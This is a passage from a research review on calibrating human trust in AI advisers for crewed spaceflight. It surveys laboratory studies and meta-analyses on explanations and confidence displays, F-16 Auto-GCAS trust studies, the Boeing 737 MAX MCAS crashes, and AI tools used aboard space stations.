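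Overall, the students made the right choice in about 82.5% of missions with the less transparent display and 86.5% with the more transparent one. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they had chosen correctly 83% of the time. The Recommender may have improved their accuracy only with the more transparent display, although the practice missions came first, when the students had the least experience.

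With the better display, the students rejected 9% of correct recommendations and followed 27% of wrong ones. These results would meet only the first of the two limits suggested earlier for the scrubber adviser, which were 20% for each kind of error.

About half of the students also saw a label describing the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%, which matched how often the advice was right. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy. Students accepted more advice, right or wrong, when confidence was high, including 36% of wrong recommendations, compared with 26% when it was lower. The low-confidence label also didn't help them use the transparent display better. But unlike many of the pilots in the icing experiment, the students did not reject low-confidence advice outright, and accepted 87% of it when it was right.

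### When the aid is nearly always right

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a Recommender that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of 120 missions. All participants saw its final scores for each vehicle, and half also saw how it had calculated them. Every participant had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Accepting its advice counted as correct only if they got both right.

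Without the calculations, people correctly accepted the aid's advice less often when the aid was less reliable. Showing the calculations removed this difference, preventing the extra underreliance that came with a less reliable aid. It also cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and reduced workload from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100.

Seeing the calculations did not reduce overreliance. People using the more reliable aid rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations when they saw the calculations and 67% when they did not. People who saw the calculations with the less reliable aid rejected 76%. The lower rate with the more reliable aid fits the earlier arithmetic, in which checking becomes less worthwhile as advice gets better. But the more reliable aid gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations, so its figures are based on few cases.

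Trust depended on the aid's reliability, averaging 3.1 out of 5 for the more reliable aid and 2.3 for the less reliable one. Transparency had no significant effect on trust. In the 2025 Daphne study, by contrast, explanations raised trust, while accuracy had no significant effect on it. A likely reason for the difference is that Gegoff and colleagues gave people feedback after every mission and told them in general terms how reliable the aid was. People seem able to match their trust to an aid's record if they can see that record. On a Mars mission, most of that record would have to come from training.

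The same group later separated the recommendation from the information behind it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, people decided faster and more accurately when they received recommendations. Additional information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation, even though people without recommendations seemed to study the information more closely.

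This result seems to conflict with the study of pilots, in which recommendations increased overreliance. The results may differ because the vehicle display contains everything relevant to the choice, while the pilots' system had no information about the traffic at Hanover. If so, recommendations are most useful when the software has all the relevant facts and riskiest when it lacks one, as it would during a fault its designers didn't foresee.

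The vehicle task is a good test of calibration, but it is not much like spaceflight. Participants always choose between two options, so rejecting wrong advice gives them the right answer, and they make the same kind of decision more than a hundred times.

### Other tests of the three-level model

The Australian researchers based their displays partly on Chen and colleagues' three levels of transparency, which cover what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Other experiments based on this model have had more varied results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes one study in which people accepted more right advice and rejected more wrong advice as transparency increased. By contrast, Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and others in which transparency made people agree with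 advice more often, reject wrong advice less often, and become less able to tell right advice from wrong.

Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested the levels separately. They had 180 people play an online game about defending cities against missiles. New missiles appeared every four or five seconds. A first-level display numbered the missiles in the order players should shoot them. A third-level display showed the path the software planned to take between targets.

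When players had only a display, the numbers raised their scores by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with playing unaided, while the planned path lowered them by 0.08. Yet players gave the path a slightly higher average trust rating (4.1 out of 7, against 3.7). Trust and reliance also did not rise and fall together in sessions with an automatic aiming aid. The paper contradicts itself on whether displays should describe the situation or guide the player's choice, so it is little help with that question. Of these tasks, the game is the least similar to a crew's work, except perhaps in the first minutes of an emergency with many alarms.

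### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, accuracy and trust both rose with transparency, but students rejected wrong advice no more often. Reporting only accuracy or only trust would have made transparency look like a clear success.

Time pressure matters in the missile game, and probably for the NASA pilots with six aircraft to land. It is a weaker explanation for the vehicle experiments, because people generally had time to look for a missing symbol. Students who decided correctly in the 2024 experiment took about 11 of the 25 seconds available, and people in the 2023 experiment typically used less than 20 of their 60 seconds. Gegoff and colleagues can't tell whether people failed to look or looked without understanding what they saw, and suggest tracking eye movements to find out.

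The form of the information may matter too. Gegoff and colleagues think people decided faster in their experiment because the display used icons and graphs, whereas earlier studies mostly used text. The graphs may have helped people confirm correct advice quickly without encouraging them to look for mistakes. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by presenting the same information as text and as graphics.

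The effect of expertise is harder to judge because no experiment with professionals both varied the reasons given for advice and measured how people responded when the advice was wrong. NASA's planner always gave its best option, and Cartocci and colleagues did not record whether controllers accepted the algorithm's solutions. McGuirl and Sarter varied confidence information, not reasons. The best evidence that explanations do little to reduce overreliance therefore comes from people who had learned the task that day, and the finding may not apply to astronauts.

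## Laboratory studies and meta-analyses outside flight

Studies outside aviation and spaceflight have tested explanations on far more people than flight studies have, with tasks such as predicting incomes and labelling pictures. On average, explanations raise trust slightly. Accurate estimates of how likely the software is to be right have done more than explanations to help people tell good advice from bad. Most of these experiments are short and have little at stake, so the results apply only partly to a trained crew.

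### Confidence scores and feature explanations

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test of trust in single recommendations. Seventy-two online workers judged from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker made predictions for 40 more, choosing after each one whether to keep their own answer or use an AI model's. The model was right 75% of the time, and the workers on their own were right 65% of the time.

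Half of the workers also saw a confidence score, which showed how often the model was right in similar cases (for example, "9 times out of 10"). They chose the model's answer more often than other workers did when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. Workers who didn't see the score chose the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the score therefore helped workers calibrate their trust case by case.

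However, the workers' final answers were no more accurate. Cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, so a worker who rightly doubted the model had no better answer. A crew could avoid this problem if it had information the AI adviser lacked, for example that the valve moved when somebody turned it by hand.

In a second experiment, nine more workers saw a chart of SHAP scores instead of the confidence figure. They followed the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. The difference from the confidence group was statistically significant, but nine people are far too few to show that such charts never help. The result is plausible because the chart shows which facts influenced a prediction, not how often such predictions are right.

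Zhang and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations had raised both trust and accuracy in detecting deception. The AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers from the AI, and because it was so much more accurate than they were, agreeing with it more often was enough to improve their results.

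Bansal and colleagues (2021) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. According to *Why not both?* (2025), participants who saw the AI's prediction and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve performance further.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some researchers have tried to reduce overreliance by making people think before they accept an answer. One method is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts the habit of accepting advice, for instance by asking for the person's own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cited in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), concludes in its subtitle that "cognitive forcing functions can reduce overreliance on AI".

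In many experiments on explanations, participants make their own judgment before they see the model's. Workers in the study by Zhang and colleagues had to commit to a prediction first, and could not submit it for ten seconds. An astronaut who reads a diagnosis as soon as the alarm sounds will probably rely on it more than those workers relied on the model. NASA's standard would allow a crew to make its own diagnosis first, but the crew could do so only when it had time to spare.

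### More information, added in steps

*Why not both?* tested confidence figures and explanations together. Its abstract reports 120 participants, but its methods section reports 112. Participants predicted whether people earned more than $100,000, first alone and then with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Each participant practised on 12 cases with feedback before the 16 that counted. The table lists the four groups, each shown something more than the group above it.

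| What the group saw | How often people switched to the model's answer | How often the switch was right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction | 50% | 70% |
| Plus its probability | 37% | 67% |
| Plus recall rates | 45% | 58% |
| Plus SHAP scores | 34% | 59% |

Only the group that saw the prediction and its probability did significantly better than both the model and its own unaided answers. The two groups with more information started out more accurate, which left them less room to improve. Switches were fairly rare, so the percentages in the last column are uncertain.

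The recall rates may have misled people. *Recall* is the share of people in an income group whom the model correctly places in that group, but someone deciding whether to follow a prediction needs to know how often predictions of that kind are right.

The model classified 91% of low earners correctly, and half of the cases were low earners. If that rate held for these cases, the model must have classified only about 59% of high earners correctly to reach 75% accuracy overall. Its "low" predictions would then have been right 69% of the time, because they included many high earners, and its "high" predictions would have been right 87% of the time.

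People did the opposite. When they were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw the recall rates switched to 89% of its "low" predictions but only 41% of its "high" ones. In the group without recall rates, the figures were 60% and 57%. The researchers present this as a benefit of showing recall, but it looks more like a risk. An astronaut who reads that an AI adviser recognises 91% of stuck valves could similarly conclude that 91% of its stuck-valve diagnoses are right, which may be far from true.

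People who saw the SHAP scores did learn about the model. In a test at the end, 64% of them could name the fact that had most influenced a particular prediction, while nobody in the other groups could. They were also better at predicting the model's answers and at saying what change would reverse them.

But the group was no better at spotting the model's mistakes. Only two questions tested this, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. When both the person and the model were confident, this group became slightly less accurate after seeing the model's advice, which the researchers interpret as slight overreliance. A crew could therefore understand quite well how an AI adviser works and still not recognize when its advice is wrong.

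### Software that shows or acts on its uncertainty

In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested a visual display of uncertainty on 196 people. All participants first saw only accuracy figures for two programs that read handwritten digits, and they put more trust in the one that seemed better at handling new data. About half then saw maps for two more programs, which showed each digit as a point marked certain or uncertain. This group put more trust in the program with fewer uncertain points, but the maps produced no more trust or satisfaction than accuracy figures alone.

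The two programs on the maps had the same stated accuracy. Of the 85 people who said what they had based their trust on, 36 named the number of uncertain points, while 29 looked at whether the labels on individual digits made sense. Counting uncertain points is risky because an overconfident program also has few. Participants rated whole programs and didn't decide whether to accept individual answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about case-by-case calibration.

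In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested software that requested help when it was likely to be wrong. Sixteen engineers and scientists worked with two image classifiers, both right 80% of the time. One used the probability of its chosen label as its confidence. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. For each of 50 images, the classifier indicated whether it needed assistance, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to step in.

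In the first of two rounds, with eight people, the better self-assessment cut the average number of unnecessary interventions from 9.4 to 4.1 and of uncorrected errors from 4.8 to 2.4. An 80%-accurate classifier gets about ten of the 50 images wrong, so overreliance fell from roughly 48% to 24% and underreliance from 23% to 10%. Discrimination (*d*′) rose from about 0.8 to 2.0, a much larger gain than the transparent display produced in the vehicle experiments. Trust also rose, by about 34% in the first round and 52% in the second.

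In this experiment, trust and discrimination improved together without any explanations. The task was easy for the participants, though, because they could see for themselves whether a picture showed a cat or a ship, whereas an astronaut can't recognise a stuck valve at a glance. The team's accuracy of 95% implies that participants were almost always right when they stepped in. Warmsley and colleagues also note that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment in novel situations, where NASA's requirement for a decision aid to report its limits matters most.

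### How trust can rise without better judgement

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies, mostly of systems other than generative AI, in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. At that correlation, explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust. If all the studies had compared equal-sized groups with and without explanations, the correlation would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations.

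A correlation of this kind doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Suppose explanations raise people's trust in every recommendation, right or wrong, by 0.4 standard deviations, and people follow a recommendation when their trust in it passes a fixed threshold. The other assumptions are the same as in the example of a hundred faults, with an adviser that is right 80% of the time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
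|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70% | 82% |
| Wrong advice followed | 50% | 66% |
| Correct outcomes | 66% | 73% |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Trust, agreement and accuracy all rise, but so does overreliance, and discrimination stays the same.

Most of the recent studies could not have detected this problem. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 24 measured trust only through self-reports, seven combined self-reports with another kind of measure, and two relied on behaviour alone.

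Twenty of the 33 studies dealt with explainability, and their results were mixed. Heat maps raised trust and reliance in some complex visual tasks. Other studies found that explanations slowed people down, that several kinds of explanation at once increased mental effort, or that trust did not improve. For a crew, slower responses and extra effort would be drawbacks even if the explanations were good.

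### What people and AI achieve together

Meta-analyses of performance avoid the problems of trust questionnaires, but their results depend heavily on the comparison used. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered more than 100 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Compared with that stronger member, the combination tended to do better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed people. Neither explanations nor confidence information made the combination better than its stronger member.

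Crews may still benefit from advice despite that result. In the earlier example of a hundred faults, the crew using the assistant without explanations reached 78 correct outcomes, while the assistant alone would have reached 80. The combination failed by this measure, but the crew might have done much worse with no assistant.

The same researchers have since used AI agents to conduct a much larger review of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found the same pattern. Because it covers only generative AI, many of the explanations in it were presumably text written by a model, like those a conversational adviser would give a crew.

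When the AI gave an explanation, people improved more over their unaided performance (p = 0.002). This may not mean they got better at telling good AI advice from bad. People also gained more when the AI was better than they were, so they may simply have agreed with it more often. The analysis of explanations was exploratory, and the experiments that included explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits from AI, which can be a sign of publication bias. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

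Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, found a possible reason why explanations had so little effect in the 2024 review. They recorded which of its 74 studies told people the right answer after each case. Explanations with this feedback were associated with better performance than explanations without it.

The table gives the average effects from all four analyses. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, so a *g* of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

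| Analysis | Evidence | Comparison | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | 90 studies | Explainability and trust | *r* = 0.20 (0.17 to 0.22) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 effect sizes | People with AI against people alone | *g* = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| | 370 effect sizes | People with AI against the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 1,955 effect sizes | People with AI against people alone | *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
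| | 171 effect sizes | People with AI against the better of the two | *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Berger and colleagues | 24 effect sizes | The same, with explanations and feedback | *g* = 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| | 148 effect sizes | The same, with explanations but no feedback | *g* = −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The positive estimate for explanations with feedback could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The evidence that explanations work better with feedback than without it is somewhat stronger, with Berger and colleagues putting the probability at 97%. But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies with feedback might explain the result.

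People may also make poor use of good explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments, one on deceptive text and one on the sentiment of reviews. In the deception task, all three types of explanation reliably improved decisions. Most of the potential value of explanations lay in helping people use evidence already in the text, which could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other. For the scrubber adviser, that would mean pointing the crew to a reading they had overlooked.

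### From volunteers to a crew

Five differences between these experiments and a crewed mission could change the results.

Expertise should help a crew recognise a bad reason, but it may also mean that explanations add less. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four types of explanation on two tasks, with 782 people predicting whether defendants would reoffend and 561 predicting which trees grow in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first subject than the second. Explanations had very different effects on the two tasks, though the tasks differed in more than familiarity. The 2026 meta-analysis found that online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Both findings suggest that results from crowdworkers are a poor guide to how astronauts would respond, and astronauts may well benefit more.

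The stakes in laboratory studies are also much lower than on a crewed mission. Zhang and colleagues paid workers five cents for a right answer and deducted two for a wrong one. A crew with one spare valve has far more reason to check the AI's advice, which should reduce overreliance. But high stakes could also lead people to give up on a useful adviser after one mistake. Abramson and colleagues describe an experiment in which trust collapsed abruptly after a high-stakes system made errors, but people forgave the same errors when little was at stake. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) examines how stakes affect reliance itself, but no laboratory can ethically reproduce the danger of losing a cabin's air supply.

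Training could make the crew much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice if it shows them how the adviser fails. If instructors use only faults that the adviser diagnoses correctly, training could instead teach the crew to stop checking. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study had no practice trials, and their main analysis did not test whether practice affected the results. The 12 practice cases in *Why not both?* included some of the model's mistakes, but every participant received them, so the experiment can't show their effect.

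The effects of months of use are harder to predict. A crew might learn the adviser's weaknesses or get used to accepting its advice. The typical study in Berger and colleagues' analysis had one session of about 30 cases. In three data sets that recorded every answer, people learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, if they had informative signals to learn from. Abramson and colleagues found two experiments on the timing of errors. Their results conflicted on whether early or late mistakes do more damage, but both showed that trust can recover fairly quickly. Recovery may take much longer when the next serious fault is eight months away.

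Feedback on a spacecraft would be slower and less clear than in a laboratory. If the scrubber starts again after a repair, the crew may conclude that the diagnosis was right, even if taking the machine apart and reassembling it had cleared a different fault. If Berger and colleagues are right, poor feedback would make explanations less useful. Instructors could remedy this fairly easily in a simulator, because they know the cause of each fault they plant and can tell the crew after each exercise whether the adviser got it right.

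## Evidence from systems in service and from accidents

Trust in a system in service develops over years and is affected by rumours, colleagues' experiences and real crashes, whereas a laboratory session ends within hours and uses mistakes planted by researchers. Two well-documented cases from aviation are an F-16 system that has saved pilots' lives and a flight-control function that contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Both systems follow rules that engineers wrote instead of using machine learning, and both act on the aircraft instead of advising the pilot. They still show how people come to trust software that depends on sensors, and what happens when a sensor is wrong. AI tools have also flown with astronauts, but their developers have published very little about trust.

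### How the F-16 takes control

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) stops pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes usually happen because the pilot is disoriented, overloaded or unconscious from high acceleration. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) reports that the system takes over when the pilot has 1.5 seconds left to avoid a crash. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and then returns control to the pilot.

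Engineers chose the 1.5 seconds by experiment. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit and rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers used these flights to work out the "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when a takeover would no longer annoy the pilot and the last moment when it would still work.

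Earlier designs had used height above the ground. A simplified calculation shows why time works better. If an aircraft is diving at speed *v* and angle *θ* towards flat ground, a 5 g recovery with 1.5 seconds to spare has to begin at a height of roughly

1.5*v* sin *θ* + (*v*²/4*g*)(1 − cos *θ*).

The first term is the height lost in 1.5 seconds, and the second is the height lost during the pull-up, where gravity cancels about 1 g of the 5. At 250 metres a second, the recovery would begin at about 220 metres in a 20-degree dive and 1,120 metres in a 60-degree dive. A fixed trigger height of 1,120 metres would interrupt ordinary low flying, and one of 220 metres would be far too late in the steep dive.

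The designers also ranked their aims. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then avoid a collision. This order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and it cannot protect them once they do.

Earlier systems mostly gave warnings. Lyons and colleagues note that false alarms damage trust, an incapacitated pilot can't respond, and a conscious one may misread the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre. An explanation would have the same weaknesses.

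### What made pilots trust it

Koltai, Lyons and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, and secondly because they had seen in flight tests how reliable it was. They also liked that it recovered the aircraft the way they had been trained to, and they valued a display that let them anticipate when it would take over.

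Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the system's engineers and managers, and they said that a good opinion of the team had raised their trust in the system before they flew with it. They were also more likely to trust new technology when another pilot presented it. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the programme, attribute its success partly to how well the engineers' culture matched the test pilots'.

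In Lee and See's terms, the pilots knew about the system's performance, process and purpose, but they learned most of this from flight tests, training and colleagues. While it acts, Auto-GCAS gives no reasons beyond what the pilot can infer from the display. Pilots' trust therefore rests mainly on its performance, and partly on what they had already learned about its design. Astronauts could similarly help set an AI adviser's alarm thresholds, as the test pilots did for Auto-GCAS.

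Eleven of the pilots plotted their first and latest trust in the system against how capable they thought it was, on a graph where a diagonal line represented perfect calibration. The pilots tended to start below the line and move close to it with experience, though they stayed slightly under. Koltai and colleagues interpret this as healthy scepticism, which test pilots learn in training.

The graph is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. The pilots supplied both values and had to recall how they felt at first. If a pilot overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly, the resulting point would still fall on the line. The pilots had also helped develop the system, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more positive about it.

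A later study examined trust among pilots in operational squadrons. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a four-year project that planned to track how this trust developed, and slides from the National Academies give its sample as about 500 F-16 pilots. After the first year, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, concluded from interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, based on its reliable performance, including lives saved. Pilots kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware.

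Pilots who blame hardware for each failure may often be right, but if the software itself had a flaw, they would be slow to notice it and could keep trusting the software more than they should.

The saves are unusually clear evidence of performance. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one may be more recent. A pilot who has never experienced a takeover can still learn from these cases. A Mars crew would have few such cases to learn from, because nobody else would be flying the same ship with the same adviser.

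A system's reputation can also be misleading. Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, based on a crash of an aircraft that did not have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with a different system. An explanation on a cockpit display would not correct either belief, but a public record of when the system acted or failed to act might correct both.

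### The argument over the chevrons

Two arrowheads, or chevrons, on the transparent screen in front of the pilot help the pilot anticipate a takeover. They appear at the left and right edges when the software detects a possible collision, then move towards each other and meet when the pull-up begins. The chevrons provide transparency by showing what is about to happen and when, but they don't show why.

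The test pilots disagreed about the chevrons. Supporters said that they gave pilots a chance to recover before the software did. Critics feared that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Development test pilots mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots mostly wanted them on. Ho and colleagues later found that the chevrons could change how pilots in squadrons fly.

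The test pilots already showed some sign of this. Three of the 15 said having Auto-GCAS would change the way they fly, and one reported flying lower more comfortably because of it. Others thought their colleagues needed the system but they themselves did not, which could lead them to switch it off. Given the same accurate information, one pilot could thus take more risks while another ignored it.

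How much the extra risk matters depends on what share of crashes the system prevents. The designers expected Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98% of crashes like past ones. If it does, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often to crash as often as they did without it. If a system prevented only 80% of crashes, a fivefold increase would be enough. This assumes that the new dangers resemble the old ones, which may not be true if pilots start flying in ways that the designers never tested.

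Koltai and colleagues proposed an experiment in which some pilots would fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without, while researchers recorded their altitude. Researchers would learn far more from this than from asking pilots whether they trust the system. A similar experiment for a spacecraft could measure how small a margin a crew accepts when its display includes a carbon dioxide forecast.

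### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

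Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. It operated when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, and it used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. When that sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose. A pilot could stop the movement with an electric switch on the control column, but if the high reading continued, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

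Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air accident that the flight manuals and training contained no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for crews to respond properly. The replacement sensor on the captain's side read about 21 degrees too high because a workshop had miscalibrated it. From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the cockpit displayed warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Nothing in the cockpit indicated that the faulty sensor was causing both these warnings and the nose-down movements.

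The 737 MAX was supposed to display an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed, which could have helped identify the fault. Because of a software error that Boeing had known about since 2017, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air had not bought.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had expected pilots to recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and respond with an existing procedure. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that might cause it, so the test pilots never faced the shaking control column and the other alerts at the same time. Tests of an AI adviser should also include simultaneous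 alerts, because an explanation that is easy to understand in a quiet simulator may be useless when many alarms are sounding.

### Which failures could an explanation have prevented?

The most useful explanation would have reached the Lion Air pilots before the flight. The crew that flew the same aircraft the previous evening had the same fault. A third pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew eventually stopped the tail's movement by switching off the electric motor that drives it. They did this without knowing about MCAS, so an explanation was not strictly necessary. But their maintenance report mentioned neither the shaking control column nor the switches they had used, so the next crew and the engineers lacked the evidence that would have helped them most. An automatic record of what MCAS had done, and which sensor had triggered it, could have provided that evidence.

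A live explanation might also have helped, depending on what it contained. "Lowering the nose because the angle of attack is too high" would have accurately described what MCAS was doing, but it could have persuaded the pilots that the aircraft was about to stall. "Left sensor reads 21 degrees above the right" would have given them a reason to doubt the command. The second message requires software that compares the sensors. That software could also keep MCAS from acting when the readings disagree, which is a better safeguard than asking a busy pilot to judge.

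The Ethiopian crash is a harder case for advocates of explanations, because the crew had a largely correct diagnosis and still could not carry out the remedy. After the first accident, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing how a false angle-of-attack reading could push the nose down, and told crews to use the existing cutout procedure. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the electric motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail prevented them from turning the manual wheel that moves it. They restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

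Investigators disagreed about how much the crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report of 2022 attributed it to repeated commands from MCAS. The US and French investigation agencies accepted that MCAS was central but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, including their management of engine power, which stayed near its take-off setting. A checklist that put speed control first might have reminded the crew to reduce power, but a clearer explanation of MCAS would not have.

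Boeing's main corrections changed how MCAS behaves. It now compares both sensors and stops operating if they disagree too much. It acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always counter it with the control column. Explanations were a relatively small part of the remedy. Boeing made the disagreement alert work on every aircraft, and regulators required training on MCAS.

Both MCAS and Auto-GCAS could take control, whereas a crew can ignore an AI adviser that only makes recommendations. A learned model may also fail in ways that engineers can't trace to a single rule or sensor, which would make it harder to see how to fix. The lesson about sensors still largely applies, because an adviser's explanation may rely on the same faulty reading as its diagnosis.

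### AI that has flown with crews

CIMON, a floating sphere with a screen for a face, is the best-known assistant to have worked with astronauts. The German Aerospace Center commissioned it from Airbus and IBM. Alexander Gerst first tried it on the International Space Station in November 2018, and Luca Parmitano tested a second version in early 2020. The astronauts spoke to it, and it could display the steps and pictures for an experiment, answer questions and take photographs. Its language processing ran on computers on Earth, so it would be of little use near Mars.

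CIMON helped people follow procedures but did not diagnose spacecraft faults. It could repeat or elaborate on a step, which is different from giving reasons for a recommendation. The demonstrations showed that astronauts could talk to it in orbit, but they do not appear to have produced published figures on how often a crew followed its advice or whether the advice was right.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US contractor, and Meta announced in April 2025 that a version of Meta's Llama language model was running on a computer aboard the International Space Station. They described it as a way for astronauts to search technical documents without a link to Earth. The announcement is evidence that a language model can run on board, but it is not evidence that a crew depended on one for decisions.

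In August 2025, China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that astronauts on the Tiangong station were using a language model called Wukong AI. According to the report, engineers had built it on a Chinese open-source model and added knowledge of spaceflight. One part ran on the station and another on the ground, and the crew used it while preparing for a spacewalk. News coverage said it helped with navigation and tactical planning, which could mean anything from looking up a procedure to recommending a course of action. Xinhua gave no error rate and did not describe how the model justified its answers. The report is reasonable evidence that the crew had access to the model, but it does not show that the model improved their decisions.

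Mission controllers, rather than crews, have used some of the most relevant software. NASA's Inductive Monitoring System learns from records of normal operation, and controllers have used it to monitor the gyroscopes that keep the International Space Station correctly oriented. It sorts normal readings into groups, each with a highest and lowest value for every sensor, and measures how far new readings fall outside the nearest group. Suppose the nearest group allows temperatures of 20 to 30 degrees and currents of 2 to 3 amps, and the new readings are 34 degrees and 2.5 amps. The temperature is four degrees above its range and the current is within its range, so the whole deviation comes from temperature.

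That breakdown faithfully explains the alarm, and a controller can check the temperature against other data. It doesn't identify the fault, since a bad bearing and a bad thermometer could produce the same score. The system also doesn't recommend actions, so controllers need to trust it only to detect changes.

In 2021, Lockheed Martin, which built the Orion spacecraft, announced that it was using similar software from the Japanese company NEC to detect anomalies in Orion's test data. It said the two companies intended to extend the work to Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. NEC's software learns how pairs of sensors normally vary together and flags relationships that break down, so an engineer can see which sensors no longer match. The announcement came five years before the flight and describes support for engineers, so it is poor evidence that AI advised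 the crew. Orion can fly much of its mission automatically, but it does so with conventional flight software, which press reports sometimes call AI.

| Tool | What it advised on | What it explained | Published data on trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMON, International Space Station | Steps of experiments, general questions | Further detail on a step | No figures on reliance found |
| Llama model, International Space Station | Searches of technical documents | Not described in the announcement | None found |
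| Wukong AI, Tiangong | Reportedly, spacewalk preparation and planning | Not described in press reports | None found |
| Inductive Monitoring System, mission control | Unusual readings | How far each reading was from normal | None found on controllers' reliance |
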